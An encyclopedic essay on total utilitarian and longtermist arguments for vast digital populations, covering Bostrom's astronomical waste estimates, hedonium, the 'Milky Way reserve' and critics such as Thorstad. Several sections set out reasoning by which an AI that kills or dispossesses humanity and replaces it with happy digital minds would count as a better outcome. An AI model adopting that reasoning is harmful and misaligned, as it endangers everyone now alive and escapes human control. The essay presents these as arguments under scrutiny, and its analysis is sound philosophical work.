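# Total Utilitarian and Longtermist Arguments for Digital Populations in the AI Safety Community

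## Total utilitarianism, longtermism and the people who work on AI safety

Total utilitarianism is a moral theory that ranks outcomes by their total welfare and holds that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The theory matters for artificial intelligence because computers may one day run minds that can feel, and could run a great many of them. If those minds had good lives, a mostly digital future could contain far more welfare than biological humans could ever have alone.

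People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, are familiar with this line of thought, and some accept parts of it. It has also drawn public criticism. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, is too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AIs inherit the future. Whether this criticism is fair depends on several ideas that people on both sides tend to confuse with one another.

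### The basic concepts

The **total view**, or totalism, is the part of total utilitarianism that ranks outcomes. It holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Philosophers write the value of a population as N × Q, the number of lives times their average welfare. Improving existing lives raises this total, and so does adding new happy lives. The view has a notorious implication, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living ranks above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Defenders reply that rival theories also have implications that are hard to accept, and philosophers have proved that no theory of population can satisfy every principle most people find obvious.

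On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Failing to create a happy person is therefore no loss, because it deprives nobody. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, objects that impersonal versions of utilitarianism treat persons as mere containers of good and sacrifice what is good for people to a total that is good for no one in particular. But most adherents of the person-affecting view think it bad to create a life of unrelieved misery, and they have trouble explaining why misery in a new life should count when happiness does not.

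Utilitarians are also **impartial**, meaning that they count a given amount of welfare the same whoever has it. They apply this across species, so a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human, and across substrates (the physical stuff a mind runs on), so joy in silicon matters as much as equal joy in neurons. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who rejects utilitarianism, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that this impartiality could lead utilitarians, despite their kind motives, to recommend replacing humans with AIs.

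A **digital mind** is a computer-based system capable of subjective experience, whether a copy of a human mind or a new kind of mind. Valuing minds impartially doesn't settle whether digital minds are possible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of central EA organizations who now works at the AI company Anthropic, gives a common argument that they are in *Digital People FAQ*. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a digital device that takes in and sends out exactly the same signals, so the person behaves as before. The surgeon then replaces the rest, one at a time. The person never remarks that experience is fading, because that would be a change in behavior, which the set-up rules out. At the end the brain is digital and its owner still reports being conscious. The argument only shows that the reports would continue, and someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology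 can say they would then be false. Karnofsky admits that it is hard to put a probability on whether digital people would be conscious, but he thinks that they would be is the best available conclusion. He also holds that people should care about digital people as much as about biological humans.

The extreme case is **hedonium**, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. It need not resemble a person or have thoughts, friends or projects. A digital future could be a galaxy of hedonium or a galaxy of digital people leading varied lives, and total utilitarianism alone gives no reason to prefer the hedonium. That preference also requires hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain.

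**Longtermism** is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, when deciding how to do good. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger form, on which those effects matter most, and take the far future to begin about a century from now. They count as "human" any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Including digital minds raises their estimate of future lives from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵ in the case where civilization settles the Milky Way. They start from a total utilitarian ranking of outcomes but argue that their conclusion also holds under several other rankings, so a longtermist need not be a total utilitarian.

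### A worked example

Suppose that 8 billion humans each have 10 units of welfare ahead of them, and that the resources that support them could instead run 1 trillion digital minds with 10 units each. Suppose also that these minds are conscious. The humans' total welfare would be 80 billion units, and the digital minds' would be 10 trillion, which is 125 times as much.

A builder could create the digital minds from spare resources, equal to those the humans live on, and leave the humans exactly as they were. Or the builder could take the resources the humans live on, so that the humans die and the digital minds exist in their place.

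| | Create the minds from spare resources | Take the humans' resources for them |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better: the sum goes from 80 billion to 10.08 trillion | Better: the sum goes from 80 billion to 10 trillion |
| Person-affecting view | Neither better nor worse: no existing person gains or loses | Worse: 8 billion people lose everything, and the minds would otherwise never have existed to miss out |
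| View with rights against harm | Permissible, though nobody has a duty to do it | Wrong, even if the result is better |

Creating the digital minds from spare resources produces slightly more welfare than creating them from the humans' share, by 80 billion units, so a totalist who had to pick one of the two would spare the humans. But a builder who controlled both sets of resources could use both for digital minds and reach 20 trillion units. As long as a digital mind produces more welfare per unit of resources than a human does, the total view always ranks an outcome higher if the humans' share goes to digital minds too.

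The digital minds do not have to be happy for this to hold. A trillion of them would match humanity's total welfare at 0.08 units each, less than a hundredth of the welfare of each human. Doubt about their consciousness also does little to avoid this conclusion if one simply multiplies value by probability. Ten trillion units at a probability of 0.8% have an expected value of 80 billion, so by this method anyone who thinks the minds are more than 0.8% likely to be conscious should rank the replacement higher.

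A person-affecting view gives living humans more protection, but that protection may weaken once the trillion minds exist. They would then be particular individuals too, and switching them off would be worse for them. If humans and digital minds competed for the same resources, a person-affecting view that added up gains and losses could side with the digital minds. People who rely on this view to protect humanity therefore have a strong interest in which digital minds get built, if any.

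A right against harm is a claim that others not do certain things to a person, even when doing them would bring larger benefits elsewhere. Such rights do not depend on who came first. Philosophers disagree about how firm they are. An absolutist holds that no benefit could justify taking the humans' means of life, while a moderate thinks a right can be overridden when enough is at stake. With figures like these, the moderate has to specify how much is enough.

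### From ranking outcomes to choosing acts

The total view is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, and doesn't by itself determine what anyone ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with insecticide-treated bednets costs around $4,000. Someone can agree that the world would be better if a rich stranger's $4,000 went to bednets and still think it wrong to break into the stranger's house and take it. Moving from "the digital outcome is better" to "take the humans' resources" requires the further premise that people ought always to bring about the best outcome. Total utilitarians accept this premise, at least in principle, but many people who find the total view plausible as a ranking of outcomes don't.

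Even a total utilitarian has practical reasons to hesitate before dispossessing humanity in favor of digital minds. The builder could be wrong about whether the minds are conscious, and the attempt could start a war that destroys both populations. These reasons would no longer apply if the builder knew the minds were conscious and could dispossess humanity without risking such a war.

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish between how good an option is and whether people ought to choose it. Their axiological thesis is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does far more good there than in the near future. Their deontic thesis, about what people ought to do, needs a separate argument. They argue roughly that people ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious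 side-constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and that the most important decisions today meet these conditions. A side-constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to others for the sake of a better result. The decisions they have in mind are how to spend money and which career to choose, where doing the most good does not require violating such a constraint.

Taking away the resources that people live on would violate one of the most serious moral constraints, so the argument does not extend to it. The paper also considers whether its view could justify atrocities, with the guillotine of the French Revolution as its example, and concludes that it could not. It argues that constraints this serious are close to absolute, or at least that an expected gain in value is not enough to override them, and that some other option will almost always secure a similar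 amount of long-term good without the violation.

How far that second reply applies to digital minds depends on how scarce resources are. If the builder in the example had a billion equal stocks, leaving the humans theirs would use about a billionth of the total, and the reply would be very strong. With only the one stock, sparing the humans would mean giving up more than 99% of the possible welfare, and the case for sparing them would rest entirely on the constraint.

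Other philosophers doubt that high stakes weaken ordinary morality at all. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects what he calls the Stakes Principle, which holds that when enough value is at stake, constraints and personal permissions become insignificant and one ought simply to do what is best. He also questions whether any sound argument leads from the axiological thesis to the deontic one for the kinds of long-term improvement that Greaves and MacAskill emphasize. He bases this doubt on the non-identity problem. Choices made now change which people will exist later, so it is hard to name anyone whom the worse choice would wrong.

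### Three separate questions

Disputes about digital populations usually involve three questions, and a yes to one does not commit anyone to a yes to the others.

- **Is it better?** Would a mostly digital future be a better outcome than a mostly human one? The answer depends on axiology and on whether digital minds can be conscious.
- **Is it right to bring about?** Would it be right to take resources from living humans to get there? This depends on rights and on what people owe one another, as well as on the ranking.
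- **Does anyone intend it?** This is a question about actual people, and the evidence is what they have publicly written, said and done. A philosopher's argument that an outcome would be good is no evidence of a plan to cause it.

Critics of the AI safety community often start from the first question and arrive at the third. Hendrycks is more careful at one point, where he grants that perhaps none of the people he criticizes would endorse human extinction. He worries that a utilitarian forced to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance at enormous welfare might accept some risk of extinction. Accepting that risk is different from intending extinction, and also from successionism, the view that humanity should accept or welcome replacement by AI. To show that someone accepts the risk, one would need to know how large a risk they would run and for what gain.

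### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of researchers, policy specialists and funders who work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. In 2025, around a thousand people worked full time on technical problems such as alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on regulation and policy. They work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies.

Much of the AI safety field developed in or near effective altruism (EA), and the ties remain close. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes the movement's influence on staff at AI companies, particularly those who work on safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, quotes a list of thirteen prominent people whom its compiler considers at least close to EA. Most are technical safety researchers, and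 the compiler picked them from people who had posted or commented on the movement's online forum. The list is decent evidence that these people move in the same social circles, but very weak evidence that they share a moral theory.

EA and AI safety have also become more separate. MacAskill writes that AI safety is now a field with its own institutions, and that its student groups are often displacing EA groups on campuses. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, reports that many newcomers join the field because they care about AI's risks, not because of EA. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, since global health has received much more of the movement's money for years.

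Many members of the community, including Hendrycks, reject utilitarianism. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that effective altruists and alignment researchers differ in moral outlook, and that the effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. In a poll by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, one respondent complained that many key players in AI safety are explicit anthropocentrists, people who put humans first.

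Others worry about AI only for the sake of people now alive. The safety workers Olvera knows talk about power grids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and the health of democracy, though this is one insider's impression of her own circle. Their reasoning doesn't depend on a theory about future generations. If AI could kill all 8 billion people on Earth, lowering the chance of that by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. Someone who counts only those lives and a totalist who counts trillions of future ones can work on the same safety project for years. They would disagree, however, about an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy digital minds.

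## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and its digital populations

The best-known case for caring about vast digital populations comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2003, before he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he published the article *Astronomical Waste* in the journal *Utilitas*. As long as civilization stays on Earth, energy from other stars that could have supported worthwhile lives goes unused. Bostrom called this loss **astronomical waste** and tried to estimate its size.

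### The calculation

Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, he estimates, a civilization could use each star to power a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second. He puts the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and thinks that simulating a mind's surroundings would add little to the cost. That gives:

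(10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second) ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds

These minds would all run at the same time. If each lives for about a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom's estimate of digital lives assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Astronomical waste*, states the premise that a brain's morally relevant properties, such as consciousness, depend on its functional organization. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gives another estimate that counts only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and a one-second delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. Either estimate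 is large enough for his argument.

Bostrom estimates that each star could support 10²⁵ digital minds or 10¹⁰ humans. The digital figure is 10¹⁵ times the biological one, though he does not state this ratio. If digital and human lives were equally good and each group had half the stars, the humans would account for about a quadrillionth of the total welfare. Even if the probability that digital minds are possible were one in a billion, their expected number would be a million times the biological figure. A totalist who accepts both estimates should therefore expect nearly all the potential value of the future to lie in digital lives. The estimates cover only roughly human minds, so they exclude hedonium.

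These numbers can give a strict totalist a reason to avoid diversion, meaning taking resources that living humans use or need and giving them to digital minds. The Sun is one of 10¹³ stars, so leaving it to humanity forever would reduce the digital population by one part in ten trillion. A strict totalist would still count that as a loss, because the Sun could support 10²⁵ digital minds. But if seizing the Sun raised the chance of losing everything else by more than one in ten trillion, the expected loss would exceed the gain, and the totalist would leave the Sun to humans.

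### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that even if every second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, a utilitarian should care far more about whether space is settled at all than about speeding up technology to settle it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now would change the date of settlement by years or decades. The effort to settle space might also fail altogether because of an **existential risk**, which he defines as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically.

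Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years uses up 1% of that time. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds at least 1% to the total expected value, so the two roughly cancel. If the supercluster stays usable for several billion years, the acceptable delay is longer. Bostrom therefore advises total utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their overriding priority.

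The forum entry reaches the same result with a different argument, drawing on a 2013 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so its resources probably decay by no more than about one part in 10 billion each year. A decade's delay then wastes about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over that decade reduces expected value by a thousandth, a million times as much.

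Bostrom thinks non-utilitarians can accept this too. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty can make the same argument, provided that good lives don't count for less merely because there are many of them or because they come later. He says both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, if part of what matters is diversity, and extra lives add less and less of it, the conclusion still holds as long as another significant part of value keeps growing with the population.

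A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh safety against the speed of technological development, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, extinction is bad on the person-affecting view because it cuts short existing lives, by an average of perhaps 40 years for each of the 6 billion people alive in 2003. That would be a terrible loss, but Bostrom places it in the same broad range as poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first. He then argues that people should assign at least a 1% chance to a breakthrough, perhaps in slowing aging, that lets some of those now alive benefit from the settlement of space. They might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. They would miss out if a catastrophe killed them, but also if they died of old age while waiting for safer technology.

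### Human survival as a means

Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. He had used the same definition a year earlier in *Existential Risks*. The abstract of that paper refers more loosely to threats that could cause "our extinction" or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. "Our" most naturally means humanity's, but the formal definition doesn't mention humans. His 2013 version refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and to its potential for "desirable future development", again without specifying who would do the developing.

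This hardly mattered as long as only humans could carry civilization into space. Anything that killed all humans would also have ended any realistic prospect of settling the stars, so a total utilitarian had an overwhelming reason to keep them alive. But that reason was instrumental, and it weakens if AI can continue civilization without them. An AI that killed everyone and then shut down would cause an existential catastrophe. A utilitarian would say the same of an AI that killed everyone and filled the supercluster with machines that felt nothing. But an AI that killed everyone and went on to create 10³⁸ happy minds would neither annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life nor curtail its potential, so it would not cause an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, later relied on this gap in his utilitarian case against delaying AI.

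Suppose a total utilitarian thinks that civilization has an 80% chance of flourishing across the supercluster if humans stay in charge, and an 81% chance if AI replaces them. On Bostrom's figures, the extra percentage point outweighs the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, because one second of delay prevents more than 10¹⁹ times as many lives. If the percentages were reversed, the same person would want humans to stay in charge, and the 8 billion lives would again make no difference to the decision.

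In this framework, humans' main protection is uncertainty about whether the minds an AI built would be conscious and happy. That protection lasts only until someone concludes that they would be.

Greaves and MacAskill reason similarly about AI takeover. They treat it separately from human extinction because it changes how good the future is without necessarily making its population smaller. They write that an AI that seized power might eliminate humans or suppress them permanently, then settle the stars in pursuit of its own goals with a large workforce of other AIs. Those AIs could have moral status, so their wellbeing would matter. Greaves and MacAskill consider takeover a potential catastrophe and argue for spending more to prevent it. But they fear mostly for the value of the long future, and they regard 8 billion deaths as a tiny loss by comparison.

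None of this amounts to a proposal. Bostrom's 2003 article doesn't discuss replacing humans with AI or taking anything from them.

### How the argument spread and the phrase changed

The forum entry's notes and list of related posts give a rough history. Carl Shulman, a researcher who would later write with Bostrom about digital minds, used the phrase on his blog in 2012. Christiano and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who proposed an adjustment to the argument, wrote about it in 2013. Greaves and MacAskill name Bostrom's article and Beckstead's work as precedents for strong longtermism. Bostrom gave a talk on the subject in 2015 at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. The list runs to June 2026 and includes objections as well as restatements.

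The meaning of "astronomical waste" changed over time. Bostrom had used the phrase for the value lost by settling space late. According to the entry, writers on the forums usually mean the value lost by never settling it, or by settling it badly. Shulman wrote of the astronomical waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact", and the essayist Gwern Branwen linked to Bostrom's article for the claim that human extinction would lose astronomical amounts of utility. For this newer sense, the entry suggests "astronomical stakes", which was also the title of Bostrom's talk.

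The newer usage fits Bostrom's conclusion better than the original did, because he thought the loss from delay was small compared with the loss from failure. Shulman and Branwen both name human extinction as the disaster, whereas the 2003 definition names the end of Earth-originating intelligent life. An asteroid that killed all humans would cause both, because it would leave no successor. AI could cause human extinction and survive as an intelligent successor, a difference that readers who learned the argument from the forums might not notice.

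Some forum writers do conclude that digital minds matter most. *Digital minds are most of what matters* argues that even someone fairly sure that digital minds are impossible should expect nearly all future minds to be digital, because the possible numbers are so large. Yet a contributor to *Optimistic longtermism is terrible for animals*, on the same forum, was puzzled that longtermists never seem to play down the importance of future flesh-and-bone humans and even advocate for them. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that people in the movement can repeat the numbers for years without turning against biological humanity.

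### Later estimates

Bostrom enlarged his figures in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he estimated that the matter and energy within humanity's reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he estimated that a century of emulated human life would take about 10²⁷ operations, which implies 10⁵⁸ such lives. Bostrom writes that if the happiness of one such life were a single teardrop of joy, the teardrops from all of them would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. *How big is the cosmic endowment* reposted the figure on the forum LessWrong in March 2026.

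Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated the expected number of future people, whereas Bostrom had asked how many there could be. Newberry's estimate is about 10³⁰, or at least 10¹⁴ if humanity never leaves Earth. The digital part of the estimate relies on much less advanced technology than Bostrom's. Newberry assumes that a digital mind needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that digital minds get only 1% of the available sunlight.

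| | Biological humans | Digital minds | Digital advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, Virgo Supercluster, per century | 10²³ | 10³⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom 2014, everything within reach, all time | 10³⁵ | 10⁵⁸ | 10²³ |
| Newberry, Earth, per century | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Newberry, Solar System, per century | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ | 10⁴ |

Estimates of the ratio of digital minds to biological humans range over 19 orders of magnitude, depending on the assumed efficiency of future computers and density of human settlements. Newberry points out that Bostrom's 2014 estimate of the biological population was extremely cautious, allowing a billion lives per century around each star, which inflates the ratio. Even on Newberry's own assumptions, digital minds using 1% of the sunlight would outnumber biological humans using all of it by ten thousand to one.

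Newberry's figure for biological humans in the Milky Way appears to contain an error. Newberry describes multiplying the Solar System's capacity, about 10¹⁹ lives per century, by the number of stars in the galaxy, about 10¹¹. The product is 10³⁰, but Newberry gives 10²⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat the lower number. Correcting it raises their total for a biological Milky Way from 10³⁶ lives to about 10⁴¹. The digital total of 10⁴⁵ is then about ten thousand times the biological total instead of a billion times, in line with the ratio for the Solar System.

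Greaves and MacAskill don't need such numbers for their main argument. They use an estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives, then also test 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. At 10¹⁴, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds, $100 spent on detecting asteroids does less good than $100 spent on bednets, which saves 0.025 lives. But they calculate that $100 spent on AI safety still does as much good as saving 100 lives. This depends on two guesses, that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for calculations of this kind. If the guesses are roughly right, a longtermist can support AI safety without considering digital populations.

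### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. The journal *Ethics* published a later version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). Thorstad mainly disputes Bostrom's 2013 claim that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point should save 10⁸ of them in expectation.

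Thorstad replies that this treats survival for a billion years as something people today can secure. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in each of 10 million centuries. Many longtermists put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20%. The reduction in total risk that Bostrom describes as minute would thus require cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000, and later generations, whom nobody now alive can control, would have to keep it that low.

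Thorstad also objects that estimates of this kind leave out other dangers. Saving humanity from a pandemic is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's Earth-bound case falls from 10¹⁶ to about 4 billion. Thorstad applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity. In one of the original models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the other dangers are included and the spending reduces risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He puts the cost of good global health programs at about $100 per year of life saved.

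If existential risk stays high forever, work to reduce it is less valuable, because whatever it saves will probably not last. High estimates of the risk then weaken the case for reducing it, though people in debates about AI often use them to support that case.

The same assumption undermines Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and speed. If the risk is 20% in every century, before and after people settle space, lowering this century's risk to 19% raises the expected value of the future by 1.25%. Delaying settlement by less than six years would cancel that gain, because civilization might not survive the wait. Bostrom had said that one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of over 10 million years.

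The usual reply is the Time of Perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there, perhaps because humanity spreads to other planets or learns to manage its technology. If so, getting through the next century or two secures nearly the whole future. Even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true contributes about 10¹⁴ expected lives in the Earth-bound case, far more than Thorstad's 4 billion. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also defends the case for reducing existential risk against him. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis and has argued against it elsewhere. His calculation does show how much depends on it, and anyone who rejects it, or who refuses to let small probabilities of enormous payoffs settle what to do, has little reason to call the stakes astronomical.

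Thorstad's remaining objection is that Bostrom and his successors ask how many people a region could support, while demographers ask how many are likely to live there. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3, and fertility in most developed countries has been below replacement level for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. He finds a similar effect when he slows space settlement in an optimistic model, on the grounds that settlers would spend about a thousand years filling one planet before moving to the next. The annual risk of extinction then has to be almost ten times lower for work on existential risk to beat work on global health.

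The objection becomes an argument for digital minds because people choose small families for reasons that don't apply to software, and designers could program a digital population to want to expand. Thorstad observes that those who value large digital populations may therefore want to secure their development and safety "even at the expense of" the safety and well-being of future humans. He leaves readers to judge this possible implication of a view he criticizes, and he names nobody who has accepted it. But a totalist who accepts the evidence on falling birth rates does have an additional reason to prefer digital minds to biological descendants.

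### Bostrom on timing in 2026

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of delay in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared in February (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). He at first seems to have changed sides on delay. The paper compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure disease and aging.

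Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without a launch, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence is launched and all goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, meaning x is below about 97%.

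In a richer model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If launching immediately would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by 10% each year, then under Bostrom's formula it is best to wait a little over nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. After that, more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save. In later versions, he assumes that research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. The best policy in these versions is often to move quickly until such a system exists and then to pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

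A total utilitarian using the 2003 reasoning would wait far longer. If the starting risk and rate of progress are the same, a billion years of settlement are at stake, and there are no other dangers in the meantime, they would wait until the risk falls to about one in 100 million, which takes about 170 years. Other dangers would shorten the wait, but the gap between 9 years and 170 comes from the choice of whose lives to count.

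In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly considers only people who already exist. He leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work and sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" considerations. In a footnote, he cites his 2003 article for the result that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he explained that he had planned to include the impersonal analysis but had dropped it for length and might never get to it. Replying to a critic there, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or is the one he would endorse all things considered, but he thought it might be one part of a more plausible view.

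The 2026 paper develops the person-affecting branch of the 2003 argument, which already gave speed more weight, and puts numbers on it. This changes the emphasis but does not overturn the 2003 conclusion. Bostrom had taken the same line between the two papers, according to *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on his 2014 book, which summarizes him as saying that the person-affecting perspective favors speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

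The two papers also give opposite weights to the people now alive. The total utilitarian in the 2003 paper should be extremely careful with technology for the sake of a future that might contain no humans, while the person-affecting planner in the 2026 paper accepts a substantial chance of killing everyone for the sake of people now alive. The 2026 model counts only the years that existing people get to live, so happy digital successors would not compensate for their deaths.

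## Hedonium and the proposal to reserve one galaxy for humans

Bostrom's 2003 estimate counts minds roughly like human ones. A totalist who is also a hedonist has no reason to favor such minds, because a human mind spends energy on many things besides feeling pleasure. In the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman considered how much pleasure a civilization could produce if it designed its computers solely for that purpose.

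### Pleasure per unit of energy

Shulman points out that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and that very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems using much less energy than the animals need. Designers could then strip conscious software down to the features that produce pleasure or pain. He calls the result "hedonium" if it is designed for pleasure and "dolorium" if it is designed for pain. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* credits Shulman's post with introducing the word.

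Shulman approximates the net pleasure of a settled galaxy as:

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy, and D is the pain that dolorium yields per unit of energy. The formula has no term for humans or animals. Shulman argues that if a civilization spent even a modest part of its resources on either substance, all the life on Earth and any other habitable planets would be a negligible part of the total.

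Shulman assumes by default that H equals D. In human experience, pain may seem capable of greater intensity than pleasure. He attributes this to evolution, because a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it. Someone designing hedonium would set pleasure to the maximum. If H and D are equal, a hedonist needs only moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks even weak benevolence in a future civilization could produce that surplus.

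Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman answered that the link between pain and bodily damage is a feature of evolved creatures that artificial minds need not share. Knutsson (2017) also disputes the claims about efficiency and symmetry, but accepts that someone could create beings with more pleasure than humans can feel. The disagreement affects whether a hedonist should want space settled at all. If producing pain took a tenth of the energy needed for an equal amount of pleasure, hedonium would have to receive more than ten times as much energy as dolorium for pleasure to exceed pain. The disagreement matters much less for the place of humans, who would account for a negligible share of the total either way.

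In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal would save computation. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. It might also replace common computations with stored answers, or have many minds share most of their machinery. If reward circuitry took up 1% of a brain's processing, simulating only that circuitry would produce a hundred times as much pleasure from the same hardware.

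Letting simulated people interact would also take more computation. A 2022 forum post, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, compares simulated societies to online games, which slow down when many players gather in one place because the system must update every player about every other. A hundred people who all interact form 4,950 pairs, whereas a hundred solitary castaways form none and need to keep track only of trees and rocks. Looping a single moment would take even less computation. The moment could be the instant when someone accepts a marriage proposal, without the courtship before it or the marriage after.

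### The Milky Way reserve

Bostrom returns to hedonium later in *Superintelligence*, where he discusses which values to give a superintelligent AI. One option, which he calls moral rightness, is to have the AI work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and then do it. He worries that the right thing might be bad for humanity. He supposes, for example, that the AI finds that a version of hedonistic utilitarianism is true, under which an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everyone would probably die, because existing human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

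Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom is reluctant to accept the sacrifice and says he would be inclined to prefer keeping a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", for humans. There, humans and other animals could thrive for billions of years and develop into posthuman beings. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure.

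One galaxy in a hundred billion is 0.000000001% of the total, equivalent to ten dollars out of a trillion. Humans would get a far larger share, one part in ten thousand, under the 99.99% division that Shulman and Bostrom later discussed.

Reserving a galaxy for humans would forgo a large amount of pleasure in absolute terms. Bostrom's 2014 figures imply that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, so an average galaxy could support about 10⁴⁷. Hedonium would presumably yield more pleasure than those lives, since producing pleasure is its only purpose. The Milky Way has roughly 10¹¹ stars, so reserving only the Sun would reduce the loss to about 10³⁶ lives, still more than 10²⁶ times the number of people now alive.

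Under the example's definition of permissibility, keeping any reserve is wrong because a better option exists. Bostrom accepts this and writes that someone who prefers the reserve does not have an "unconditional lexically dominant preference" for acting permissibly. A lexically dominant preference always takes priority over other preferences, which serve only to break ties. Bostrom thinks someone without this preference can still place great weight on morality.

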